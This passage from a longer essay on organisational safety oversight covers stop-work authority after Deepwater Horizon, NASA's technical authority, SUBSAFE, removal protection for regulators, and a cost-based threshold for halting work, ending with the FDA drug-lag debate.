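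The bill did make explicit that the safety regime covers workers travelling to and from the platforms. An employee may refuse to board a helicopter he reasonably believes to be dangerous, and the operator must then tell the other passengers that he refused, why, and that they may do the same. On the platform, an employer must likewise explain a worker's refusal before asking someone else to do the job. The worker who refused keeps his pay while a health and safety officer investigates. If he complains of a reprisal, the employer has to prove there was none. These rules make refusing less risky for the worker and harder for a supervisor to bypass quietly, but the worker cannot shut down the whole operation.

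### Deepwater Horizon: everyone could stop the well

Transocean owned the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* and was operating it for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Both companies' policies allowed any worker to stop a job he thought unsafe. On April 20, 2010, the crew was preparing to leave the Macondo well, which was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. Gas and oil surged up the well that evening and exploded, killing eleven people. The well leaked oil into the Gulf for 87 days.

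Earlier in the evening the crew had run a negative pressure test to check whether the cement at the bottom had sealed the well. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches whether anything flows in from the surrounding rock. If the seal is good, the pressure stays down. At Macondo the pressure in the drill pipe kept coming back, and reached 1,400 pounds per square inch. A second line into the same well showed no pressure and no flow, though the two readings should have matched. One of Transocean's crew attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", in which heavy drilling mud pressed on the fluid below, and BP's two supervisors on the rig eventually accepted the test as a success. The crew resumed replacing the heavy mud, which had been holding the oil and gas down, with much lighter seawater, and the well blew out less than two hours later.

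The presidential commission on the spill found in 2011 that neither federal regulations nor written industry standards explained how to run or interpret this test. So the crew had no set reading at which they had to stop the job, and no rule that a reading nobody could explain counted as a failure. The people with the power to stop the well didn't use it, mainly because they had concluded that the well was sealed.

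Fear may have contributed. In a survey that Transocean commissioned on the rig about five weeks earlier, 46 percent of the crew members surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions, though the rig scored relatively well on many aspects of safety management. But fear does not easily explain the error in the pressure test, because the most senior people on the job were among the men who discussed the odd readings at some length and settled on a wrong explanation.

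The Coast Guard's investigation also found confusion over who was in command during the emergency. One man commanded the rig while it was connected to a well, and the master commanded it when it was under way or in an emergency. After the explosions, the master asked the other man's permission to disconnect the rig from the well. The disconnect then failed, so the hesitation may have made no difference, but it should have been clear before the emergency who would be in charge.

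### The American rules that followed

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the US offshore safety regulator, added stop-work authority and ultimate work authority to its rules on safety management systems in 2013 (Federal Register, 2013). Its predecessor had encouraged companies to adopt these systems voluntarily, until the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion led the agency to require a comprehensive system from every operator.

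Under the current eCFR text, every worker has the authority and responsibility to stop work that creates an "imminent risk or danger", without fear of reprisal. This covers any condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, so a worker doesn't have to wait until an accident is minutes away. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in a safe and orderly way. Operators must teach the procedure to new workers and review it at every safety meeting.

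Ultimate work authority deals with the confusion over command. The operator must identify one person who is in charge of the facility, or of the whole operation if several facilities are working together, and everyone aboard must know who it is at all times. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action they judge most effective.

The same person decides when work resumes. He can end a stop by finding that the danger has passed or never existed. He needs no second opinion from outside the facility and only has to record the decision in writing "as soon as practicable". Under these rules, a worker at Macondo could have stopped the job over the pressure readings, been given the same bladder-effect theory, and seen the work restart. The 2013 rule removes an excuse for not stopping, but a determined or mistaken manager can still restart the work within minutes.

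Workers also have to believe the promise that they won't face reprisals. Joseph Leimkuhler, a drilling executive at LLOG Exploration, told a workshop that offshore workers needed legal protection like that of airline staff (National Academies, *Current Systems for Worker Responses to Unsafe Conditions, Worker Interventions, and Reporting*, 2018). In the airline scheme, a committee drawn from the carrier, the workforce and the FAA reviews each safety report. If it accepts the report, neither the employer nor the FAA can punish the person who made it. The committee rejects reports involving crimes, drugs, lies or deliberate disregard for safety, among other exceptions. BSEE doubted that it had the legal power to grant such protection. Leimkuhler credited the scheme with the absence of passenger deaths in US airline crashes since 2009, but he offered no comparison that would separate its effect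 from that of better aircraft or training. The scheme also protects people who report a problem, which is easier than stopping a job in front of the whole crew.

At the same workshop, Randy Sawyer, a county hazardous materials official, explained that California's refineries divide the power differently. Any employee may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury, and may recommend shutting down a unit, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to shut it down. That operator understands the process and can stop it safely, but is still part of the refinery's operating staff.

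### What makes a halt power usable

The three powers compare as follows:

| | US rocket flight abort | Newfoundland stop order | US offshore stop-work authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop | Range officer or onboard computer | Chief or operational safety officer | Any worker |
| Grounds | Breach of a limit set before launch, or a coming loss of control over the abort | Reasonable belief that serious injury is likely | Risk of death, serious harm or significant environmental harm |
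| Speed | Usually seconds | As soon as an officer learns of the danger and gives the order | Immediate |
| If information is missing | Abort if the rocket could cross a limit | Work continues unless an officer acts | Work continues unless someone objects |
| Who may lift the stop | Nobody, once the flight has ended | Chief safety officer or a judge | Person with ultimate work authority |
| Lapse | None | 72 hours for a field officer's order unless the chief confirms it | When that person finds no danger |

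Giving more people the power to halt does not make up for vague grounds for using it. None of the 126 people aboard *Deepwater Horizon* had the separate job of deciding whether the pressure test had failed. A written rule that any returning pressure meant failure, unless someone off the rig approved another reading, would probably have helped more than doubling the number of people with authority to stop. An independent safety officer aboard would have needed the same rule, or enough knowledge of wells to reject the bladder theory without it.

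Numerical limits are harder to write for a drilling job than for a rocket's path, and harder still when nobody has seen the hazard before. The organisation can still decide beforehand that when a result can't be explained, work will wait until someone explains it. The officer then doesn't have to win an argument to stop the work, but he does have to reject bad explanations, which takes knowledge and some nerve.

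A halt means little if a manager can lift it an hour later, so the decision to restart should belong to the officer or to someone else with no stake in the schedule. The Canadian arrangement comes closest to this. It also lets the operator take the matter to a judge, which makes a strong power easier to defend against the complaint that one official can close an oilfield on a whim.

The number of past stops is a poor measure of whether workers feel able to use their power to stop a job, because a platform with no stops may be safe, or its workers may be afraid to speak up. During the American rulemaking, one commenter proposed that operators commission an independent, anonymous survey at least every three years to check whether workers felt able to stop the job. BSEE saw value in the idea and said it would consider it for future guidance or rules, but left it out of the 2013 rule.

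## What makes a safety officer independent

A safety officer's freedom to stop something depends partly on whom he reports to, which an organisation chart shows. It also depends on who chose him, who pays him and his staff, who judges his work, who can dismiss him, where he gets his facts and what work he can expect after he leaves the post.

### Appointment, money, access and career

Many large companies give the safety manager at each site two bosses, the head of the site and a safety chief at head office. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* (Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo) explains why the two rarely have equal influence. Usually only one of them picks the safety manager, sets his goals and appraises his work. That boss has more influence because the safety manager wants his approval as well as a bonus. If the head of the site holds these powers, head office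 only gives advice, and it hears about a problem when the site chooses to ask. A company can instead have head office appoint and appraise the safety manager, who then provides services to the site.

Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA's programmes paid for the safety staff who checked them. A programme could therefore decide how much checking it received, and staff had a reason to be lenient with whoever funded their jobs. A similar problem arises when companies pay their own auditors. Control over the amount matters most. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, but Congress sets that budget, so a reactor owner who resents an inspection cannot cut the agency's funding.

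On US Navy ships, the safety officer works under the executive officer, the second in command, but may go directly to the captain about safety. The officer can therefore report a problem even if the executive officer won't listen. But the captain is also responsible for the ship's mission, and the safety officer is not independent of him. The Rogers Commission found a worse arrangement at the Marshall and Kennedy space centres, where, before the *Challenger* accident, the safety offices reported to the organisations they were supposed to check.

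An officer also needs his own people and data, or he will end up repeating the project's figures. The Commission found that the headquarters office responsible for safety and quality across NASA had a staff of about 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth of his on flight safety. Whatever its place in the organization, an office of that size could not have rechecked the history of a booster joint.

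An officer's independence may depend as much on his next job as on his current salary. An engineer who spends three years in a safety post and then returns to a project may find himself working for someone whose launch he delayed. After *Columbia*, NASA tried to offer another career path by creating senior technical posts, called technical fellowships, with pay to match that of executive managers. The director of the Navy's reactor programme serves for eight years, so he has little need to please the people around him to get a better posting soon.

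### Vaughan's dilemma

In 1990, Vaughan published an analysis of why NASA's own safety bodies had failed to catch the *Challenger* booster problem. She drew on research into how government agencies regulate business. A regulator and a firm are separate organisations, so the regulator has difficulty finding out what the firm is doing. They also depend on each other, so the regulator tends to bargain and is slow to punish. Vaughan found both problems within the space programme.

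NASA's internal safety, reliability and quality staff worked close to the hardware and could attend the engineers' reviews. But they relied on the agency for money, personnel and standing, and NASA reduced all three as it came to see the shuttle as a routine vehicle. A separate crew safety panel, which had brought engineers and astronauts together since 1974, ceased to exist in 1981 as the test flights were ending.

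Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel did not need NASA's approval, but they worked part-time, covered the whole agency and relied mostly on what NASA's staff told them. They therefore had little chance of singling out the booster joint among thousands of critical parts.

Keeping a safety officer at a distance from the engineers protects his judgement but makes it harder for him to learn about problems. An officer who works in their building hears about soot behind a seal soon after they find it, but he also has lunch every day with people who want the flight to go ahead. An outsider has no such friendships, but he may never hear about the soot.

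Vaughan studied one agency after a disaster, so her analysis cannot show how often such bodies succeed. If an insider had quietly had a part replaced in 1983, a sociologist would have found little trace of it. The dilemma is also less rigid than it appears, because an outsider with the right to read every record, summon any engineer and commission his own tests may know more than an insider who is left out of meetings. After *Columbia*, NASA tried to combine the two positions by keeping its checkers inside the agency but moving their pay and reporting lines outside the programmes.

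### NASA's warrant holders and what replaced them

The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority with sole power to waive technical standards. NASA first gave that power to individuals. The administrator made the chief engineer the agency's technical authority, and the chief engineer delegated parts of it to "warrant holders", experts he selected by name. The shuttle had separate warrant holders for the orbiter, propulsion and ground operations, and others covered engineering disciplines across the agency.

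NASA's policy set three conditions for warrant holders. Their funding had to come from outside the programmes, they could not report to a programme or project manager, and their technical authority had to be separate from any programme's management. They and the engineers who helped them charged their hours to a common pool. Warrant holders approved or refused departures from technical requirements, and each built a network of "trusted agents" around the agency who gathered data for them. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center, where they could get help with urgent technical problems.

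On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same authority as a programme manager. Neither could overrule the other, so unresolved disagreements went up to headquarters. The warrant holder had less power to call a halt than a range safety officer, but a manager could no longer settle a disagreement by outranking him.

The arrangement did not last long. Michael Griffin became administrator in 2005, and by 2006 he was moving technical authority into NASA's existing engineering organisations. The directors of NASA's centres, the heads of their engineering departments and a chief engineer for each project now held it. Griffin kept the principle that programme managers should not set their own safety requirements. In an email to senior staff, he described three separate statements that the administrator should receive before a flight:

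- the technical authority certifies that the requirements, if met, will support safe operation;
- the programme manager certifies that the programme has met them;
- the safety staff certify that the manager has complied.

Griffin made the change partly to clarify who decided what. Some engineering managers had come to think they owned every requirement, including what a mission should achieve, which he wanted programme managers to decide. Engineers could argue with those decisions, but only the administrator's office could overrule them, and Griffin said doing so would be "a big deal". The new arrangement also gave authority to the people who knew the work best and let whole departments own the standards, each of which had previously depended on one named expert.

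In Vaughan's terms, NASA gave up some distance between reviewers and projects so that the reviewers would know more about the work. An engineering department that supplies people to a project now also judges whether the project's design is acceptable. A centre's director has his own reporting line to the administrator, but he wants the projects at his centre to prosper because they employ much of his workforce.

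Two features of the first design survived. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* state that people hold technical authority only through formal delegation traceable to the administrator, and that projects do not fund them. If a holder and a manager disagree, the dispute rises one level at a time on both sides until someone resolves it, with the administrator deciding if necessary. This preserves a route for dissent, but each level takes time and brings in someone more senior who may have promised a launch date.

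In 2017, NASA began reviewing whether the arrangement matched the Columbia board's intentions. According to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), the review team first proposed narrowing the scope of formal technical authority, but senior managers kept both the scope and the independent funding after hearing comments from around the agency. They also told the chief financial officer to work out the minimum set of posts that needed independent funding and to find the gaps, which NASA was still doing fifteen years after the *Columbia* accident. The managers also asked for a clearer and, where appropriate, faster route for dissenting opinions. The participants were NASA's own offices, including the technical authorities whose powers were under review.

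Flight results do not show which design was better. The shuttle flew 22 more missions after *Columbia*, most of them under the later arrangement, without losing another crew. But it had lost two vehicles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two in three chance of completing another 22 safely. NASA had also redesigned the tank's foam and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so even a much longer safe run would not show what the technical authority had contributed.

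### SUBSAFE and what its record can prove

The Columbia board drew much of its thinking from the US Navy's submarine and reactor safety programmes. The submarine programme, SUBSAFE, began after USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive in April 1963 with 129 men aboard. It is limited to the parts that keep the sea out of a submarine and allow it to surface after flooding.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. A programme manager is responsible for building or maintaining the submarine on time and within budget. A separate technical authority decides which designs, materials and repairs are acceptable, and the programme manager may choose only among those. A third group, responsible for safety and quality, audits the work and checks that each critical part has documentary proof, such as a test record for a weld, because a shipyard's assurance that the weld is sound does not count. The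 Navy does not certify the submarine without this proof, so the people who want it to go to sea must supply it.

Dividing safety oversight between a technical authority and auditors addresses a weakness in a single safety office. The technical authority knows the engineering but might become attached to its own past decisions, and the auditors can expose a gap in the evidence without being the Navy's best engineers. A programme manager would have to persuade both groups to accept a doubtful repair.

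Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. No certified submarine has sunk. If the old rate had continued, the Navy would have lost about 21 more submarines by now, so luck cannot explain the difference.

However, much of the improvement came before SUBSAFE. Many of the 16 lost submarines were small early boats or were on wartime service. In the roughly 18 years between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines. USS *Cochino* sank in 1949 after battery explosions and fire, and USS *Stickleback* sank in 1958 after a collision with a surface ship. Of the three losses, only *Thresher* was the kind of accident SUBSAFE was designed to prevent.

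One such loss in 18 years would imply three or four over the next 63, and at that rate the chance of none is about 3 percent. That still favours SUBSAFE, but a rate based on a single sinking could easily be several times too high. *Scorpion* is the nearest thing to a comparison between certified and uncertified boats, but it is only one boat, and nobody knows for certain why it sank.

Even if SUBSAFE deserves most of the credit, the record cannot show how much of it belongs to the separation of authorities, because the Navy introduced better materials, a stronger system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks, stricter records and more training over the same period. An organisation that copied the separation of authorities but not the welding records should not expect the same result. The programme does show that a strong separate authority need not bring work to a halt, since three groups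 have shared authority in this way for decades while the Navy has continued to build and operate submarines.

### Hopkins's case for central control

NASA and the Navy each run a fairly small number of very expensive craft, but an oil company may have dozens of refineries and platforms, each with its own manager and profit target. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has studied several industrial disasters, argues that such companies should control major hazards from the centre. He thinks culture follows from structure, and that decentralised structures let production take precedence over safety. In *Organising for Safety*, he rejects the common view that a company can fix its culture through campaigns to win hearts and minds.

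Two of his main examples come from BP. Before the explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had given refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining their responsibilities for process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Before the Macondo blowout, engineers in BP's regional businesses answered to local line managers. If an engineer proposed a safer method, the manager could weigh it against production and cost before any senior engineer had judged its technical merits. Head office wrote guidelines but did not check how the sites applied them.

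Monteiro and two colleagues, including Hopkins, looked for the same pattern at an oil and gas producer. In 2016 and 2017 they sat in on meetings, interviewed staff and read internal documents. They describe three situations in which they believe the company's decentralised structure contributed to a bad outcome.

The study shows how a safety argument can be overruled inside a business unit. It is a weak test of the general claim, because the researchers chose the company for its highly decentralised safety function and had no centralised company to compare it with. They accept that decentralised firms may produce safe outcomes and that regulators, contractors and other influences also matter. They argue that a company with many semi-independent sites makes so many separate trade-offs between production and safety that a manager somewhere is likely to make a careless one.

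Centralisation also creates a backlog of decisions at the top, where people respond more slowly and know less about each site. In a sudden emergency, someone on site must have the power to stop work, as a field officer on a Newfoundland platform does. Hopkins's case for centralisation is stronger for slower decisions, such as whether to replace a corroding pipe this year or run it for another two. The researchers limit their argument to managerial decisions of this kind, which need planning and investment.

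Central control also doesn't guarantee independence. A safety chief at head office doesn't answer to the refinery manager, but may still answer to a chief executive who has promised investors lower costs. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the plant's owner, TEPCO, created an internal safety group that reports directly to its board of directors. This makes the group independent of the company's executives, but its role is to monitor and advise, and it has no power to halt operations.

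### Whether managers stop feeling responsible

Some managers and engineers object that a separate safety officer weakens everyone else's sense of responsibility. They argue that the project manager can then concentrate on the schedule and assume the officer will refuse anything dangerous.

TEPCO's history suggests that company leaders stop tracking a risk when they think it belongs to somebody else. The company's central list of risks did not include a severe nuclear accident, its worst risk. TEPCO explained that nuclear safety was the job of the department at the plant, so the central risk meetings did not record it. That department was part of line management, so the problem can arise even without an independent officer.

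The best reply is to give the officer a separate task and leave the manager's task unchanged. Under Griffin's three statements, the programme manager must personally certify that the vehicle meets its safety requirements, and the safety staff then check his claim. Under the Navy's instructions for ships, the chain of command is likewise primarily responsible for safety, and the safety organisation must not relieve anyone in that chain of his duties. A manager who signs a false or careless statement remains responsible for it even if the officer missed the fault.

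Signatures can become routine, and three people may each sign because they trust the other two. It helps if the officer can send back an inadequate case without repairing it himself, because once he fills in the missing analysis he is doing the manager's job. Nobody appears to have measured whether managers become less careful after an organisation appoints a separate officer.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped write the Columbia board's report, disputes the assumption that safety competes with productivity. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that the most effective ways of preventing accidents raise output. If she is right, a good manager already has a reason to protect safety. But the gain comes over years and across a whole organisation, too late to help a manager who faces a delay the next morning.

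### Protection from dismissal

An officer with his own budget, staff and data will still hesitate to stop an important activity if somebody can dismiss him for it the next day. For much of the last century, US law protected members of many regulatory commissions by letting the president remove them only for cause, usually defined as inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NRC's five commissioners had this protection.

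In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors faster. The next month he removed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, though Hanson's term had four years left. The schedule pressure came from the president, whereas at NASA it had come from programme managers.

A year later, the Supreme Court ruled on such removals in a case over Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. On June 29, 2026, the Court held six to three that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove FTC commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld such restrictions.

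The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises part of it. An agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing in federal court. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the majority had unsettled more than a century of practice.

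The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The NRC makes binding rules for private companies and decides whether they may run reactors, so the Court's reasoning very probably applies to its members too. The Court did not say whether the president may also directly remove lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint, which could matter for safety staff below commissioner.

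On the same day, however, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, citing a distinct historical tradition. It found that the administration had not let Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss for cause, argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The dissenters asked why only monetary policy should have this exemption. A nuclear regulator could make a similar practical argument for insulation from politics, but it has no comparable history to cite.

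A regulator can be independent of industry without being independent of government. A commissioner may own no shares in reactor companies, owe them no favours and not want to work for them, yet still know that the president can dismiss him for refusing a licence. If the president wants reactors built quickly, a company can complain to the White House instead of trying to influence the commissioner.

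Supporters of the ruling see this as accountability. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Republicans welcomed more control by an elected president, while Democrats and some former officials feared political interference in fields including nuclear energy. The power to remove commissioners can also help safety, because a president can use it to remove one who has grown too close to the industry, whereas strong protection would keep that commissioner in office until the term ended. Whether presidents more often use the power this way or to interfere will depend on what they want from their regulators.

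Legal protection was also slow before the ruling. Lower courts ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case. About 15 months passed between her dismissal and the final decision. An officer who wins such a case may return long after the event he wanted to stop.

Congress still has other ways to slow a president who wants compliant regulators. The Senate can refuse to confirm replacements. Congress can require a minimum number of members for a commission to act, or a majority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. These rules make it harder to push through a hasty licence. They could also prevent a short-handed or divided commission from ordering an unsafe plant to close, so Congress would need to set different voting rules for granting and withdrawing permission.

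## What stopping too often costs, and where to set the threshold

An officer who is hard to dismiss or defund may still do the job badly by halting events too often. A halt delays a launch or leaves a well undrilled, and in medicine it can keep a working drug from dying patients. The officer therefore needs some idea of how much danger justifies a halt.

### A threshold for stopping

Suppose an activity has a probability p of causing serious harm, and the harm would cost L. Stopping costs C and prevents a share e of the loss, which is less than all of it if some damage has already happened or some of the hazard remains. If the activity goes ahead, the expected loss is p × L. If the officer stops it, the expected loss is C plus the part that stopping cannot prevent, p × L × (1 − e). Stopping is the cheaper choice when

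C + p × L × (1 − e) < p × L

which simplifies to

p × L × e > C

Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, a stop would prevent half of that loss, and the delay would cost $50 million. Stopping is worth it if the probability of the accident, p, is above $50 million ÷ $5 billion, or 1%. An officer is therefore right to halt the work at a 2% risk, even though the accident would not have happened 98 times in 100. The night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's side was looking for proof that the motor would fail, which amounts to a threshold near 100%.

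An early stop needs less justification than a late one. If the officer acts when only 5% of the loss is still preventable, the threshold in this example rises to 10%. C should also include any danger the stop itself creates, as stopping a reactor might. Mistakes about money matter as much as mistakes about p, because an estimate of L ten times too low makes the threshold ten times too high. Managers usually supply the estimate of C and have a reason to make it high.

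The officer rarely knows p. He might think there is an 80% chance that it is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 10%. The average is about 2.1%, which gives going ahead an expected cost of $208 million, against $154 million for cancelling. If he must choose now, he should stop the activity, even though p is probably well below the threshold.

A short hold may be better than either. If a week's investigation costing $5 million would reveal p, the officer could let the work continue in the safe case and cancel it in the dangerous one. The expected cost would then fall to $123 million. The hold is worth paying for only because its result could change the decision. If every plausible value of p were above 1%, investigating first would only add $5 million to the cost.

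Irreversible losses lower the threshold. An organisation that accepts a 0.9% risk on a hundred occasions has about a 60% chance of at least one accident. That may be tolerable if it can pay for the accident and carry on. If one accident would destroy the organisation, L must include everything it would have done afterwards. If that were worth another $40 billion, the threshold would drop from 1% to 0.2%. A delay also usually leaves the choice open, since a rocket kept on its pad can fly next week, while the loss of a crew can't be undone. But some stops are irreversible too, as when a spacecraft misses a launch window that won't recur for years, or a patient dies while a regulator waits for another trial.

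### Why the better officer can have the worse record

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 events that reach an officer are dangerous, and that a missed stop costs 100 times as much as a false stop. This is the same ratio as in the first example, where a $50 million halt could prevent $5 billion of damage. A strict officer catches 90% of the dangerous events and wrongly halts 10% of the others. A lenient one catches 50% and wrongly halts 2%. With the cost of a false stop as the unit, their results are:

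| Officer | Dangerous events halted | Missed stops | False stops | Total cost | Share of halts justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 1 | 99 | 199 | 8% |
| Lenient | 5 | 5 | About 20 | About 520 | 20% |
| Halts everything | 10 | 0 | 990 | 990 | 1% |
| Halts nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | None made |

The strict officer costs the organisation less than half as much as the lenient one, but 99 of his 108 halts are unnecessary. Managers who judged the officers by their number of unjustified halts, or by the share of halts that were justified, would prefer the lenient one. Counting only accidents would be no better, because an officer who halted everything would have a perfect record.

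If the strict officer halts everything the lenient one would, he also halts about 83 further events, of which only 4 are dangerous. These extra halts lose 79 units through false stops and save 400 by preventing missed ones. The lenient officer would do better if a missed stop caused less loss than about 20 false stops. Real organisations seldom have the figures in the table, because false stops are hard to identify.

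### Blame and the cautious regulator

Line managers have a reason to set the threshold too high, but an independent officer may have a reason to set it too low. If he would take the full blame for an accident but feels only a tenth of the cost of a delay, he will stop the activity in the first example at a 0.1% risk instead of 1%.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, has been the main test of this suspicion. It is a regulator, not an officer inside a firm, but it can refuse a product and has no share in the revenue. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, as saying that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals that the agency had not tried to count them. Schmidt could find no hearing that had investigated a failure to approve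 a drug.

The free-market group FEE makes the same point about the press in *A Deadly Caution* (2015). Reporters can name the victims of a bad drug, but people who die for lack of a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". However, Schmidt had an obvious interest in complaining about his critics in Congress, and the FDA also faced pressure in the other direction. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told a Senate hearing that the industry had a thousand times more influence on the FDA than consumer groups did. We can't tell from incentives alone which pressure had more effect.

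### The drug-lag debate

Congress tightened the drug law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market because she thought the testing inadequate. Even so, its promoters had distributed more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to American doctors, and Seidman reports ten deformed babies born to women who got the drug in the United States and took it early in pregnancy. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. It also gave the FDA control over testing in people and removed the deadline for the agency's decisions.

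The number of new drugs then fell sharply. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a chemical formula never sold before from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated how many there would have been under the old law. He fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs mainly from the size of the market. Projected forward, it gave about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the 1962 law. A comparison with Britain gives a rough check. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but about half as many in 1966–71.

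The fall in new drugs would have been harmless if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman used the American Medical Association's evaluations to count every drug that might be ineffective or worse value than a cheaper one. He found 16 among 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 among 94 from 1964–70. He estimated that such drugs wasted $17.3 million a year before the law and $3.4 million after it. The saving was small compared with the benefits that patients lost. He concluded that, overall, the law acted like a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

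Peltzman thought the FDA had cut good and bad drugs alike, much as an arbitrary quota would have. His own figures could support a more favorable view of the FDA, because the share of doubtful drugs fell from 20% to just under 10%. With so few drugs, the change could be luck, though the odds of that were only about 7 in 100. The 1973 article didn't consider safety, but Peltzman did in a longer study. He weighed occasional disasters like thalidomide against delays to major advances, and suggested that the country would probably be better off accepting more disasters to get those advances sooner. Seidman calls that analysis "highly speculative", since nobody knew how many disasters or advances to expect.

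At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied to Peltzman that the decline had begun before 1962, which his model already allowed for, and that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly stable for 22 years. He later responded that the FDA's test of importance was subjective and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged him to name one valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman declined, because he was not a pharmacologist and because his case rested partly on drugs that nobody had developed.

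The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs on sale in Britain and America and named several that he thought American patients should have had. Two of them, practolol and oxprenolol, treated heart conditions in some asthmatics who could not tolerate the American alternative. America's halt on practolol looked mistaken in 1973 but much better a few years later. The drug had damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

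Wardell's wider complaint still had substance. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official had been able to block heart drugs, and that he distrusted whatever the companies told him and believed there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new heart drug between 1968 and 1972. Its managers began removing the bottlenecks in 1970, and in 1974 Wardell told senators that the FDA had improved markedly. At the same hearing, the head of its drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials of a lag. The case is good evidence that one official with a veto and little supervision can stop too much for years, but weaker evidence of how many patients died as a result, because none of the participants measured that well.

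### A different error rate for each disease

The stopping rule suggests that the FDA should be less strict about some diseases and stricter about others, because the losses differ. Its critics usually ask it to be less strict in general. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated how much stricter or less strict it should be for different diseases.

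A conventional drug trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. Lowering that limit keeps out more useless drugs, but also fails more effective ones unless the trial is made larger. Montazerhodjat and Lo compared the harm of each error. They scored the severity of a disease from 0 to 1, by adding the deaths it caused to the years people lived with disability and dividing by the number of people affected. They scored the harm of a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 for every disease, the score they calculated the same way for the adverse effects of medical treatment. Refusing an effective drug for pancreatic cancer, which has a severity of 0.71, is then about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, refusing an effective drug is less harmful than approving a useless one.

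They then found the trial size and pass mark that would minimise the expected harm to patients, assuming that half of all candidate drugs work. The best error rates ranged widely:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
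| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

By these figures, the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and about twice as lenient as it should be for prostate cancer. The published version of the calculation (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact numbers. If 60% of candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer work instead of 50%, the best error rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The method also assumes that every drug's side effects are equally bad and that a drug either helps by a fixed amount or does nothing.

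A looser standard would also change which drugs companies submit, because, as *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) explains, too loose a policy makes unpromising drugs worth testing. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and an approved drug earns $1 billion. A company can then expect to profit from testing a worthless drug whenever its chance of passing by luck is above 5%. At 27.9%, the company would earn an average of $279 million from a $50 million trial. Far fewer than half of the candidates would then work, which would undermine the assumption behind the looser standard. The paper recommends an error rate of about a quarter of the ratio of trial cost to revenue, or 1.25% in this example.

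The same thing could happen to a safety officer. Project managers who know that he lets doubtful cases through have less reason to fix them first, but people may stop telling him about problems if he halts almost everything.

The FDA has begun to allow some trial designs with no fixed false-positive rate. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency's draft guidance of that year permits them in specific contexts if the company and the agency agree on the design. The company must justify the design by other measures and test it against a wide range of scenarios.

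### Trial monitoring committees and repeated looks

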